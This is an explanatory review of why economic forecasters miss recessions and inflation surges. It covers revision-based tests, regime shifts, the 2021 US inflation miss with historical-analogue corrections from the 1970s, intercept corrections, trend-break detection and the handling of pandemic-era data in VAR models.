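The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that forecasters spread out their revisions for psychological reasons: "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". An and colleagues tested whether one revision predicts the next. When the consensus forecast fell by 1 point between October and April, it fell by a further 0.35 points on average between April and October. For the IMF the figure was 0.21. In recession years the link was not distinguishable from zero, although forecasters made much larger cuts over the summer than in other years. They seem to have been responding to new bad news more than reacting late to old news, though the estimates for recession years are imprecise.

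Forecasters also have careers to think about, and predicting a recession that never comes makes them stand out in a way that missing one along with everybody else does not. In Bloomberg's *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), Loungani suggests that economists lack incentives to get downturns right, since they have no money at stake and a miss rarely ends a career. An and colleagues treat the missed booms as some evidence against this explanation, because a forecast of strong growth carries no obvious stigma. But that argument is weak if forecasters fear being far from the crowd in either direction.

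A central bank has another incentive to revise slowly, because forecasting inflation above its target for years amounts to predicting its own failure. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2025), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, found that the European Central Bank (ECB) tends to under-predict inflation when the rate at the time of forecasting is above about 1.8 percent. An ordinary test for bias does not detect this, because the projections are unbiased on average. Tabor's newsletter, *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), puts the bias at 0.10 to 0.37 percentage points and reports that it peaks one to four quarters ahead.

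The result doesn't depend on the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, because the three economists excluded it, along with the financial crisis and the pandemic. Wrong assumptions about interest rates, exchange rates and oil prices don't explain the bias either, and standard models err in the opposite direction, so it probably comes from judgement. Sweden's central bank also reported in its review of 2025 that judgement had improved its forecasts on average, but that its long-range inflation forecasts were more biased than those of its models. *The bias of the ECB's inflation projections*, a policy brief by Granziera and her co-authors, raises strategic forecasting as a possible reason for the ECB's bias, but a sincere belief that policy would soon bring inflation back to target would produce the same errors.

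### What breaks do to the revision test

The revision test assumes that errors and revisions are related in the same way throughout the sample. Suppose inflation shifts up in one decade and down in the next. Forecasters mostly revise upward and under-predict in the first decade, then mostly revise downward and over-predict in the second. Even if the size of a revision is unrelated to the error within either decade, upward revisions will go with positive errors in the pooled data, and b will be positive.

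The estimates change a great deal between periods. Hajdini and Kurmann's slope for inflation drops from 1.01 to 0.11 when the sample starts in 1983. Tabor, in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, reports slopes of 1.12 for the 1970s and 0.07 for 1980 to 2019. Similarly, for government budget forecasts, Chocobar, Claeys and Poplawski-Ribeiro, in *Fiscal Forecasting Rationality Among Expert Forecasters*, attribute the full-sample evidence against rational forecasting to reactions to sudden large shifts.

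In 2026 Joshua Stillwagon formally tested SPF inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2016 for breaks. The *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* reports that the consensus slope was significantly positive only after 1999. Before then, the slope was insignificant, but the intercept a was significant and changed over time. Individual forecasters overreacted in every period, which the full-sample estimate had hidden. The breaks line up with changes of leadership at the Federal Reserve.

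A nonzero intercept means that forecasters missed by a similar amount however they had last revised their forecasts. A location shift produces this kind of error. Stillwagon's results for the years before 1999 therefore suggest that forecasters had the average wrong, which is a different problem from reacting slowly to news.

The studies all find that the slope is unstable but differ on when it was positive. Tabor and Roman Frydman find a significantly positive slope only from 1972 to 1974, whereas Stillwagon finds one after 1999. Hajdini and Kurmann, using ten-year windows, find a high slope in the 1970s and again from the 1990s to the mid-2000s. The data are quarterly and cover only a handful of regimes, so they are unlikely to give a firm answer.

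Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, found that none of eight standard descriptions of forecasters, some rational and some behavioural, could account for the instability. Tabor and Frydman argue that forecasters are rational but face changes that nobody could have predicted, even probabilistically. This explanation fits the data, but it would fit almost any pattern of shifting errors, so it is hard to test.

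### When missing a rare regime is rational

A single-number forecast is usually an average over possible outcomes. If growth would be 3 percent in a normal year and −3 percent in a recession, a forecaster who puts the chance of recession at 12 percent should forecast 2.3 percent. The forecast falls below zero only when the chance of recession exceeds 50 percent. A competent forecaster with no special information would therefore miss nearly every recession a year ahead, as the consensus did.

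Warning more often would have produced more mistakes. In the data of An and colleagues, someone who always forecast a recession would have been wrong in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases, compared with 153 for someone who never did. In April of the year before the one being forecast, the consensus missed 148 recessions and raised 8 false alarms, which made 156 mistakes, three more than if it had never forecast a recession. By October of the year being forecast, it was wrong in only 68 cases. Always forecasting a recession would make sense only for someone harmed at least 7.5 times as much by a missed recession as by a false alarm.

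Forecasters can avoid the penalty for false alarms by being vague about dates. In an early 2019 survey of American business economists cited by Bloomberg, 10 percent expected a recession to begin that year, 42 percent in 2020 and 25 percent in 2021. A recession did begin in 2020, but the pandemic caused it.

The same reasoning applies to changes that last. For much of the early 1970s, traders priced the Mexican peso for future delivery below its fixed exchange rate with the dollar. They looked wrong every year until 1976, when the government let the peso float and it lost almost half its value. Economists call this a peso problem. The traders had been allowing for an event that was unlikely in any one year, and a researcher with data only up to 1975 would have concluded that they were biased.

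Hajdini and Kurmann show that even forecasters who understand the economy perfectly make predictable errors of this kind when it switches between regimes. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent in normal times and 6 percent in a high regime. A normal year has a 5 percent chance of being followed by a high-regime year, and a high-regime year has a 50 percent chance of being followed by a normal one. The best forecast for the next year is then 2.2 percent in a normal year and 4 percent during the high regime. While the high regime lasts, the forecaster under-predicts by 2 points every year, which looks like stubbornness. When it ends, the forecaster over-predicts by 2 points. The errors cancel over a long enough period, but their simulations suggest that this can take longer than the surveys have existed.

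### How to tell sluggishness from caution

Rational caution can explain a long run of small errors or a short run of large ones, but a long run of large errors is much harder to defend, unless someone has picked it out from hundreds of series. In the example, each miss during the high regime equals the gap between the two averages multiplied by the chance that the regime ends. If that chance is 50 percent, each miss is 2 points, and a run of ten has a probability of about one in a thousand. If the chance is 10 percent, each miss is only 0.4 points, and a run of ten happens about a third of the time. This calculation assumes that forecasters can estimate the chance of the regime ending, but they have no data for that if the regime is new.

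Caution should also cause errors in normal years. The forecaster in the example over-predicts by 0.2 points in every normal year that follows a normal year, while someone who ignored the risk would not. An error that small is hard to find in noisy data, so asking forecasters for probabilities would be a better test. If they regularly gave a 2 percent chance to events that happen in 12 percent of years, caution would not explain their misses.

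Hajdini and Kurmann propose a more formal test. They simulate an economy with regime shifts many times, calculate what fully informed forecasters would predict, and check how often the revision test gives slopes like the real ones. When they used a standard model of the US economy in which monetary policy switches between regimes, their test did not decisively reject rational forecasting. But the model's implied forecasts generally differed from those in the SPF, so this type of regime shift doesn't explain the survey record.

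If forecast errors were purely rational, a correction chosen in advance would do little to improve later forecasts. *Beating the "pros" with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimated how rigid SPF forecasts are. The estimated rigidity rose from near zero for quarters that had already ended to 0.81 for those more than two quarters ahead. Correcting for it halved the mean squared error in tests that imitated real-time forecasting, making the typical miss about 30 percent smaller.

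This is good evidence that the consensus revises slowly. Halperin and Mazlish also improved on the consensus, especially at long horizons, although they mention earlier research that found no such gain within a year. But a correction can stop working. For example, adding each revision a second time would have improved the consensus inflation forecast in the 1970s, when the slope was about 1, but worsened it from 1980 to 2019, when the slope was near zero.

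## The 2021 inflation miss and forecasts built on past episodes

In 2021 US consumer prices rose faster than in any year since the early 1980s, and none of the main forecasters had predicted it. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, argues that the models failed mainly because high inflation was rare in the data used to estimate them, and that a more sophisticated equation would have helped little. He shows that simple forecasts based on the 1970s come much closer to actual inflation. These forecasts work well for 2021 only if the forecaster picks the right part of the 1970s, and they would have been badly wrong by 2023.

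### What forecasters expected

Stevanović measures inflation as the monthly change in the consumer price index (CPI), converted to an annual rate. On that measure it averaged 6.93 percent over 2021. He compares this with the forecasts for 2021 that institutions published during the year, all in percent:

| Forecaster | What they forecast | First forecast of 2021 | Last forecast of 2021 | Average over the year |
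|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | CPI | 2.5 (February) | 4.6 (November) | 3.89 |
| Blue Chip | CPI | 2.0 (January) | 4.6 (December) | 3.37 |
| CBO | CPI | 1.9 (February) | 3.4 (July) | 2.65 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | PCE price index | 2.4 (March) | 5.3 (December) | 3.83 |

The averages include forecasts made after much of the inflation had already happened, so they understate how wrong the early forecasts were. In another respect the comparison is too harsh, because the forecasters were predicting different measures of inflation. Federal Reserve policymakers forecast the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which rose by 5.96 percent on the same calculation. Blue Chip's panel was probably forecasting the rise in the average price level from 2020 to 2021, because its December figure of 4.6 percent is close to the actual rise of 4.7 percent. Prices climbed throughout 2021,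 so this average rose by less than prices did between December 2020 and December 2021.

In the first Survey of Professional Forecasters of 2021, respondents expected inflation of 2.2 percent over the following year, but it turned out to be 7.3 percent (Montes-Galdón 2026, *Deep-π*).

Forecasters then caught up at different speeds. The gap between the top and bottom quarters of SPF forecasts widened from 1.4 points in the first quarter to 2.3 in the third, then narrowed as most forecasters accepted the higher figures. Google searches for "inflation" and coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* stayed flat until May. This resembles the slow updating described in the previous section, and rational caution doesn't seem to explain it. According to Stevanović, a 2026 version of Hajdini and Kurmann's model accounts for the forecast errors of the 1970s but not for those after 2020.

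### Why the sample mattered

Stevanović starts from a standard model:

next month's inflation = α + ρ × this month's inflation + θ × this month's surprise + noise

Using data from January 1960 to December 2020, he estimates α at 0.49 and ρ at 0.86. The model's forecasts return towards a long-run average of α/(1 − ρ), or 3.5 percent, so its forecasts for 2021 run from 3.43 percent in January to 3.58 percent in December.

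He explains the low figure by treating the sample as a mixture of two regimes, a normal one (N) and a rare one with disrupted supply and high inflation (C). If the sample has T months, the estimated intercept is roughly

α ≈ (months in N / T) × α_N + (months in C / T) × α_C.

As C's share of the months shrinks, the estimate approaches the value for normal times. The years 1973 to 1980 make up 96 of the 732 months, or 13 percent. If inflation averaged 8 percent in those years and 3 percent in the rest, the whole sample would average 3.65 percent. Another forty quiet years would cut the share to 8 percent and the average to 3.4 percent. More data from quiet years would therefore make the model worse at forecasting the next burst of inflation.

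The formula is a simplification, because pooling two regimes also distorts the estimate of persistence, ρ, but the main point holds for any model that gives every month equal weight. Tests for structural breaks would not have helped either, because the most recent figures in December 2020 were still low and the data contained no break.

### Borrowing from the 1970s

A forecaster who expects a rare regime can give more weight to the few months of past data that come from it. Stevanović chose the 1970s because they too combined disrupted supply, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy. He tried three historical-analogue methods, each using data only up to December 2020.

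One is a kind of intercept correction that reuses old errors. He estimated the model on data up to January 1978, forecast the next twelve months and recorded the errors. He then added the first month's error to the forecast for January 2021, the second month's to the forecast for February, and so on. For example, the model had under-predicted inflation in April 1978 by 5.1 percentage points, so he raised the March 2021 forecast from 3.5 to 8.6 percent. Because the choice of 1978 is somewhat arbitrary, he also tried the average errors from 96 starting months between 1973 and 1980.

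Another method is to re-estimate the whole model using only data from 1973 to 1980, which raises α to 0.83, ρ to 0.90, and the long-run average to about 8 percent.

The last method weights every past month by how closely its oil-price growth, z, matches that of December 2020:

weight of month t ∝ exp(−½ × ((z_t − z_Dec 2020) / b)²)

The bandwidth b sets how quickly a month's weight falls as it differs more from December 2020. Stevanović's procedure selected a b of about 23 percentage points, so a month that differs by 23 points gets 61 percent of the weight of an identical month, and one that differs by 70 points gets about 1 percent. The resulting estimate uses the equivalent of only 33 months of data.

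For comparison, he ran models meant to adapt by themselves. A regime-switching model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-inflation state. Another model lets its coefficients drift over time. Five machine-learning models, including a random forest and a neural network, use about 128 monthly series. The last column below, calculated from his monthly forecasts, shows the average absolute error for a single month.

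| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (%) | Average monthly miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from 1978 | 6.83 | 2.8 |
| Average errors from 1973–1980 | 5.00 | 2.6 |
| Re-estimation on 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.1 |
| Weighting by oil-price growth | 7.82 | 1.9 |
| Standard model, full sample | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| Regime-switching model | 3.29 | 3.8 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 5.3 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00 | 4.2 |
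| Actual inflation | 6.93 | |

The regime-switching model gave almost no probability to high inflation because the latest data showed no sign of it. The model with drifting coefficients did worst because it had adjusted to the falling prices of early 2020, just before inflation rose.

The forecast that used errors from 1978 came within 0.1 points of actual inflation for 2021 as a whole, but this was largely luck, because its misses in individual months happened to cancel. Month by month, it was off by 2.8 points on average, against 3.5 for the standard model. Stevanović reasonably defends the annual average as the right test because policymakers needed to know whether 2021 would be a year of high inflation, not what would happen in each month.

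He repeated the exercise for eight other price indices. Re-estimating on 1970s data came closest for five, oil weighting for two and the 1978 errors for one. But for core CPI, which leaves out food and energy, oil weighting forecast 2.2 percent, the same as the standard model, when the actual figure was 5.3. Adaptive models could also forecast too high, as when the regime-switching model predicted 11.2 percent for the PCE index, nearly twice the actual figure.

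### Models that did better with the same history

Stevanović concludes that the forecasts failed because the models, whatever their type, were estimated on samples with too little high inflation. Two neural networks are evidence that this conclusion is too strong. *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap (2022)* describes a network trained on data that ended in 2019 and had the same small share of high-inflation years. It forecast inflation consistently above 4.5 percent from the last quarter of 2020. The network relied heavily on a job vacancy index and allowed a very tight labour market to raise inflation more than proportionally. Montes-Galdón's network, which he re-estimated each month, forecast close to 4 percent in early 2021, when the SPF forecast was 2.2 percent.

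Both papers came out after inflation had surged, so hindsight may have influenced their designs. The first network also predicted far too large a fall in inflation in 2020. Over 2021 to 2023 as a whole, Montes-Galdón's year-ahead forecasts were slightly less accurate than those of a plain autoregression with twelve lags, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The sample and the model are hard to separate anyway. *LGB+* (2026) notes that most machine-learning forecasts can be written as weighted averages of past outcomes, so the weights in effect determine which past periods serve as analogues. With the right inputs, such a model can give the 1970s a large weight without a researcher selecting those years. But many inputs and a flexible model don't guarantee that the relevant years will get a large weight. Stevanović's five machine-learning models had both and still forecast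 3 percent.

### Older households and simulated economists

Some people did expect higher inflation. In February 2021, the median respondent over 60 in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations expected 4.0 percent inflation over the coming year, compared with 3.0 percent among those under 40. By mid-year, the older group expected nearly 6 percent and the younger group less than 5 percent. The gap had almost disappeared by 2024. Older respondents were also more certain of their forecasts.

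Stevanović interprets this using Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel's theory that people estimate how inflation behaves from what they have lived through. Someone who remembers the 1970s has experienced higher average inflation and expects a rise to last longer. The weight people give each new figure is inversely proportional to the length of their experience. Someone with 15 years of experience gives the latest inflation figure more than three times the weight that someone with 50 years does, so their expectations catch up quickly once inflation rises. This matches the gap that opened in 2021 and later closed.

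Stevanović acknowledges that the survey data don't rule out other differences between the age groups. Before 2020, when inflation was low, older respondents already expected about half a percentage point more inflation than younger ones. A group that always expects more inflation will be more accurate when inflation rises. Even so, the over-60s' February forecast was about 3 points too low.

To test the theory under controlled conditions, Stevanović asked two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, to forecast 2021 inflation while playing economists with different careers. With data up to December 2020, the "experienced" economist, who remembered the 1970s, predicted 3.87 percent on average, and the "young" economist predicted 2.42 percent. The gap peaked at 1.70 percentage points with the April data and shrank to 0.38 by October.

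Both language models had been trained on text that discusses the 2021 inflation. Stevanović assumes that this leakage raises both characters' forecasts by the same amount and so does not affect the gap between them. But phrases such as "OPEC oil embargo" in the experienced economist's instructions might lead the models to draw on later articles that compare 2021 with the 1970s, in which case the leakage would affect the gap. The instructions also told the young economist to hold a view of inflation "anchored to the low-and-stable dynamics of the past two decades", so that character's lower forecast is little evidence of how real economists form their views.

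### Choosing the episode

The forecast depends on which past period the forecaster uses to re-estimate the model. Stevanović tried 56 windows, starting between 1970 and 1977 and ending between 1978 and 1984. Of these, 34 gave inflation forecasts for 2021 between 5.5 and 8.5 percent, and even the weaker ones beat the standard model. The forecast also depends on the software. For his preferred window, 1973 to 1980, one program gave 6.19 percent and another 7.69, because they search for the best-fitting coefficients in different ways and, with only 96 months of data, many sets of coefficients fit about equally well.

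Reusing past errors is much more sensitive to the choice of starting point. Starting points from September 1977 to April 1979 gave forecasts of 6 to 8 percent for 2021. Those in 1974 and 1975 gave negative forecasts, because the model had over-predicted inflation when it fell in the recession after the first oil shock. A forecaster who had rightly chosen the 1970s as the comparison could therefore still have predicted falling prices.

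Stevanović also tested the methods on 1979, using the first oil shock to forecast inflation as of December 1978. Inflation averaged 12.45 percent in 1979, and the standard model forecast 8.00 percent. Adding the errors from 1973 raised the forecast to 12.92 percent, and re-estimating the model on 1973 to 1975 gave 9.08 percent. Oil weighting gave 7.71 percent, worse than the standard model, because oil prices had not yet begun to rise quickly.

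This is useful evidence, but we already know that inflation surged in 1979, as it did in 2021. The method also needs testing in years when a forecaster might have used the 1970s as a guide and been wrong. The summer of 2008 is one candidate. Oil passed $140 a barrel, twice its price a year earlier, and CPI inflation exceeded 5 percent for two months. Inflation then collapsed as the financial crisis deepened.

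In July 2021, three White House economists compared six earlier episodes of US inflation in *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode* (Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi, 2021). They judged 1946 to 1948 a better match than the 1970s. After the war, as after the lockdowns, goods were scarce and households had savings to spend. Inflation passed 20 percent in 1947, but the episode lasted only about two years, and the economists suggested that inflation could decline quickly this time too, once supply recovered.

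Inflation kept rising for another year, so the comparison encouraged too much optimism in the short run. It was a better guide to how the episode would end, since twelve-month inflation peaked in June 2022 and was back at about 3 percent a year later. Stevanović calls the 1970s essentially the only precedent in the postwar data, but his data begin in 1960, so none of his methods could have selected the 1940s.

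Hindsight may also have affected how he set up the test. He lists the Global Supply Chain Pressure Index among the signals visible in December 2020, but the New York Fed (2022) did not introduce that index until January 2022. The underlying data on shipping costs and manufacturing did exist earlier. He also matched months on the growth of oil prices because their level at the end of 2020 was moderate. Matching on the level would probably have given less weight to the oil shocks.

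Stevanović did use the 1970s in a May 2021 forecast, which was far above any other available at the time. He had lived through the Yugoslav hyperinflation, and he leaves open whether his forecast showed good judgement or was a coincidence. Inflation was already visible by then, with the March figure above 6 percent, so forecasting it was easier than it had been in December.

Other economists are more doubtful about analogies. Rudd, at the Federal Reserve, studied the rise of inflation in the 1960s, another popular comparison, and found "few useable lessons" in it. One safeguard is to record the choice of analogy before the outcome is known. *Déjà vu* (2019) describes a procedure called structured analogies, in which experts independently and anonymously list similar past cases and rate how similar each one is. In 2021, disagreement among such experts would at least have shown that the 1940s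 were a serious alternative to the 1970s.

### What happens after the first year

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović had already tried the approach on the Covid recession in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery* (2020). They took the errors their models had made from the third quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2011 and added them, quarter by quarter, to forecasts of GDP growth from the first quarter of 2020. The first official estimate for that quarter was a fall of 4.8 percent at an annual rate.

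| Forecast for first quarter of 2020 (annual rate, %) | Original | With 2008 errors added |
|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 1.66 | −1.66 |
| New York Fed | 1.68 | −1.44 |
| Models using stock-market volatility | −0.34 | −4.66 |
| Models using industrial production | −1.33 | −0.54 |

The correction moved most of the forecasts in the right direction, but it made those from the industrial-production models worse. Re-estimating those models on 2008 to 2011 alone, with no errors added, gave a forecast of −4.22, close to the outcome. For the second quarter, the correction lowered the SPF forecast from 2.1 to −7.4 percent. Output fell at an annual rate of around 30 percent, which no one could have predicted from the experience of 2008.

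The correction also made the models' forecasts more alike. A single common factor explained 65 percent of the variation among the forecasts before the correction and more than 94 percent after it. This agreement was not evidence of accuracy, because the models had all made similar errors after 2008 and adding those errors moved their forecasts in similar ways.

The 2008 analogy helped with forecasting the start of the recession but made the forecast of the recovery worse. Growth after 2008 was slow for years and the models had kept over-predicting it, so the corrected forecasts assumed another slow recovery. On average, they predicted that US output would stay below its pre-pandemic level until at least the end of 2022. The uncorrected models mostly predicted a return to that level during 2021, and output did pass it in the first half of that year. By early 2022, according to *A Neural Phillips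 Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, private consumption had also caught up with its old trend.

The 1970s analogy would have done the same to inflation forecasts. Stevanović's forecasts stop at December 2021, but we can extend them using his coefficients. The version estimated on 1973 to 1980 has a long-run average of about 8 percent, and when run forward from December 2020, it predicts about 8 percent for each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Consumer prices rose 6.5 percent during 2022, 3.4 percent during 2023 and 2.9 percent during 2024. The miss for 2023 is nearly 5 percentage points, larger than the standard model's miss in 2021. The standard model, with its long-run average of 3.5 percent, would have been about right for 2023.

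Restarting the 1970s model from the latest data each month would not have solved the problem. Once inflation was down to 3 percent, the model would have predicted a return to nearly 7 percent within a year. Its forecasts would form a hedgehog chart like those of the productivity forecasters, with each forecast heading back towards 1970s inflation. Stevanović leaves the question of how to choose the episode systematically to future work, and he gives no rule for dropping one. A correction based on the latest error, which the next section covers, at least fades as the errors do.

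Montes-Galdón's network had a similar problem, although nobody had imposed an analogy on it. In 2021 the labour market had tightened before inflation rose, and re-estimation built that link into the network. The labour market was still very tight in mid-2022, so the network's estimate of trend inflation reached 10.7 percent that June, just as inflation peaked. By December, after several months of lower inflation, re-estimation had cut the estimate to about 4 percent. The professional forecasters anticipated the fall earlier, probably in part because they expected inflation to return to normal, as they had when they missed its rise.

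## Adjustments made after a shift has begun

A forecaster who adjusts a forecast using errors from the 1970s has to decide that the 1970s are the right comparison. Waiting for the first errors of the new regime removes that choice, because those errors show directly how far off the old model is. But the forecaster then has very little data, sometimes a single observation, and part of every observation is noise.

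### Correcting with the latest error

The simplest intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the growth example, average growth falls from 2 percent to 0 and the outdated equation keeps predicting 1. The first miss gives an error of −1. Adding that to the next forecast of 1 gives 0, which is right. The forecaster doesn't need to know why growth fell or what its new average is.

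Forecasters made such adjustments long before anyone worked out why they help. Lawrence Klein, a pioneer of large economic models, described his "add factors" in 1971. Sceptics called them "con adjustments". *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) recounts that Hendry once asked a Federal Reserve economist why he adjusted his forecasts if his model was good. Advising a UK parliamentary committee in 1991 changed Hendry's mind, and he and Clements then published a theory of why the corrections work.

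The algebra is short. If y(T) is growth in the latest year,

model's forecast = 1 + 0.5 y(T)

latest error = y(T) − 1 − 0.5 y(T−1)

corrected forecast = y(T) + 0.5 (y(T) − y(T−1)).

The 1 cancels, and it was the only part of the equation that depended on the old average. Differencing the model, which means rewriting it to predict the change in growth, gives the same last line, with half of the latest change carrying over into the next one. Adding a model's latest error to its forecast is therefore the same as differencing the model. The same cancellation happens in large systems of equations, where the latest values replace the averages that the model estimated from decades of data.

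An even simpler rule ignores the model and predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's. Both rules are robust devices, and both reduce accuracy when nothing has changed. In calm times the latest error is pure noise, so adding it to the next forecast doubles the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) from 1 to 2. The last-value rule raises it only to 1.33. Growth varies around its average with a variance of 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33, and half of any departure from that average will disappear within a year. The rule doesn't account for this, which adds 0.25 × 1.33, or 0.33, to the unavoidable error of 1.

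Once the average has moved by d noise standard deviations, the uncorrected model's mean squared error is 1 + 0.25d². This exceeds 1.33 when d is more than about 1.15, and exceeds 2 when d is more than 2. For smaller shifts, leaving the model alone would still give a lower mean squared error than correcting it, even if the forecaster knew that the average had moved.

A forecaster can smooth the adjustment by adding the average of the last four errors to the forecast. Much of the noise then cancels, but errors from before the shift take four years to drop out of the average. Pooling means averaging forecasts from different methods, such as the model and the last-value rule. The table gives each method's mean squared error one year ahead, after growth has settled at its new average and four errors have been observed.

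| Forecast | No shift | Average moves by 2 | Average moves by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Same as last year | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Model plus latest error (or differenced model) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model plus average of last four errors | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of the model and last year's value | 1.08 | 1.33 | 2.08 |

The smoothed correction looks best in the two shift columns, but only because it has had four years to adjust there. One year after the average has moved by 2, its mean squared error is 1.81. Adding the latest error gives 2, the same as the uncorrected model, but it removes the bias. Forecasts corrected this way miss in both directions, whereas the uncorrected model's are nearly always too high, and a government that budgets on forecasts that are too high accumulates debt.

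Whether a robust device is worth using all the time depends on how often averages shift. Someone who always used last year's growth as the forecast would lose 0.33 in each calm year and gain 0.67 in each year when the model's average was wrong by 2. The rule helps overall only if the model is that far out of date in more than one year in three.

Data revisions add to the error in corrected forecasts. If the statistical office first reports growth 1 point too low, the model's forecast comes out 0.5 points too low and the corrected forecast 1.5 points too low. A forecaster should lower the forecast after a real downward shift but raise it after a measurement error like this one, so mistaking one for the other makes the forecast worse. Corrections can also make forecasts worse in an economy that switches back and forth between recession and growth, since a forecaster may add the error from a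 recession just as the recovery starts.

### UK growth from 2008 to 2011

The recession of 2008 and 2009 offers a test on real data. Competing models of UK GDP growth use data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast one quarter ahead for the 14 quarters from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. Some are plain autoregressions, which predict growth from its own past values. Others are vector autoregressions (VARs), in which growth, inflation and interest rates each depend on the past values of all three.

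The uncorrected models fitted the past most closely but failed badly in the recession. Adding the latest error to the forecast or differencing the model avoided significant forecast failure, but made the margins of error much wider. For annual growth, autoregressions with an intercept correction had the smallest typical errors. For quarterly growth, the differenced VAR did best, although the ordinary VAR with the same estimated coefficients gave some of the worst forecasts. Adjustments that used the models' coefficients generally beat those that ignored them, such as the last-value rule. The old model's estimates of how growth moves from one quarter to the next were still useful, even though its average was wrong.

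The pooled forecast never ranked first or second, but an average of several methods rarely beats all of them. The argument for pooling is that nobody knows in advance which method will do best. Rossi cites evidence that the variables that would have helped predict the 2007 to 2009 crisis differed from those that help in normal times.

The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. It used GDP figures as published in July 2011, after statisticians had revised many of them. Using annual growth also helps intercept correction, because the annual figures for two successive quarters have three quarters in common, so a large error tends to persist.

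By contrast, the corrections did not improve forecasts of UK unemployment, which did not shift in those years, and they made the forecasts for 2010 worse. But robust devices forecast unemployment better than the models did in 1944 to 1949 and in 1975 to 1980, when its average did shift. Which method forecasts better therefore depends on whether a shift has happened, and the forecaster is still trying to find that out.

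### Detecting a trend break from two or three errors

Adding the latest error to the next forecast corrects too little when the trend itself has changed, because the error grows each period. Castle and colleagues use the growing errors to work out what kind of break has occurred.

Their forecaster starts from a model in which the logarithm of the price level follows a trend line. When a forecast misses by much more than usual, the forecaster adds an impulse indicator, a variable equal to 1 in that month and 0 in all others. It absorbs the error and leaves the rest of the model, including the old trend, unchanged. If the miss was an outlier or a measurement error, the next forecast will be fine. If the next forecast misses in the same direction by more, the forecaster adds a second indicator and tests whether a single new term can replace both. The candidates are a step in the level, a new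 straight trend, and a trend that rises quickly at first and then flattens. The forecaster keeps whichever term makes the indicators unnecessary, and that term affects all later forecasts, though the forecaster may have estimated it from one or two observations.

The economists simulated the test 10,000 times with 80 observations before the break. When the break changed the trend by at least four standard deviations of the noise per period, the test detected it from the first forecast error more than 90 percent of the time. It detected a break half that size by the second error. In both cases, the gap between the old and new trends had by then reached about four standard deviations. By the same rule, a slowdown of 1 percentage point a year in a series with noise of 1 point would take about four years to detect. When there was no break, the test raised a false alarm in about 1 percent of cases,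 as intended.

Forecasters who assumed a new trend when there was none made larger errors, especially when they estimated the trend from a single observation. The increase in error was small and shrank as data came in. Mistaking a one-off outlier for a new trend could also make forecasts worse than not adjusting them, so the economists usually wait for a second error before adjusting.

They then replayed the UK's inflation surge, using monthly consumer prices. The model's typical error had been 0.2 percent of the price level, but prices were 0.7 percent above the forecast in April 2021 and above it again in May. They replaced both indicators with a single flattening trend, and forecasts up to September had a typical error of 0.15 percentage points. New breaks followed in October 2021 and in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From the April 2022 break, the revised model forecast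 16 months ahead with a typical error of 0.47 points, and it tracked annual inflation through its peak and the first eight monthly falls. A fourth break, in October 2023, marked the slowdown.

This is impressive for a method that uses no data except past prices, but hindsight helped. The economists knew when inflation had surged, and they chose different trend shapes for different breaks. They acknowledge that part of the predicted fall in annual inflation is arithmetic, because prices had risen so fast a year earlier. Each model also worked only until the next break, so a forecaster using the method would have been badly wrong and then recovered four times in two and a half years. Data released after the economists settled on the last model provide a cleaner test. That model's forecasts for April to August 2024 were generally too low, with a typical error of 0.43 points.

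In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle and colleagues applied the same procedure to UK money demand after 1984, when current accounts began to pay interest. Two or three periods were again enough to detect the new trend.

### What to do with the pandemic months

The data from the spring of 2020 raised a different problem, because a handful of extreme observations can dominate the estimates of a model fitted to decades of data. US payrolls fell by about 15 percent between March and April, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. Economists largely agreed that these months needed special treatment, but proposed different remedies.

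*Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2021) tests a VAR with eleven monthly and quarterly series that the same researchers had published before the pandemic. Their only change was to leave a few months of pandemic data out of the estimation. The model's real-time forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020. After that they matched the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents could use their own judgement about lockdowns.

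*How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) argues that dropping data has a hidden drawback. The paper keeps the extreme months but allows for larger shocks in each. It estimates that shocks were about 17 times their normal size in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. The model divides each month's data by its factor, so April 2020 gets about one five-thousandth of the weight of an ordinary month. The estimated effects of a rise in unemployment exploded without this adjustment, but with it they were almost the same as those from a model whose data stopped in February.

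The two approaches therefore gave similar coefficients and broadly similar central forecasts, but very different margins of error. A model estimated without data from the spring of 2020 assumes that future shocks will be as mild as those of the previous thirty years. Lenza and Primiceri found its predictions for employment, consumption and prices much too precise. Their own wider margins depend on the assumption that the extra volatility would fade by about 20 percent a month after May 2020, which they did not yet have the data to check.

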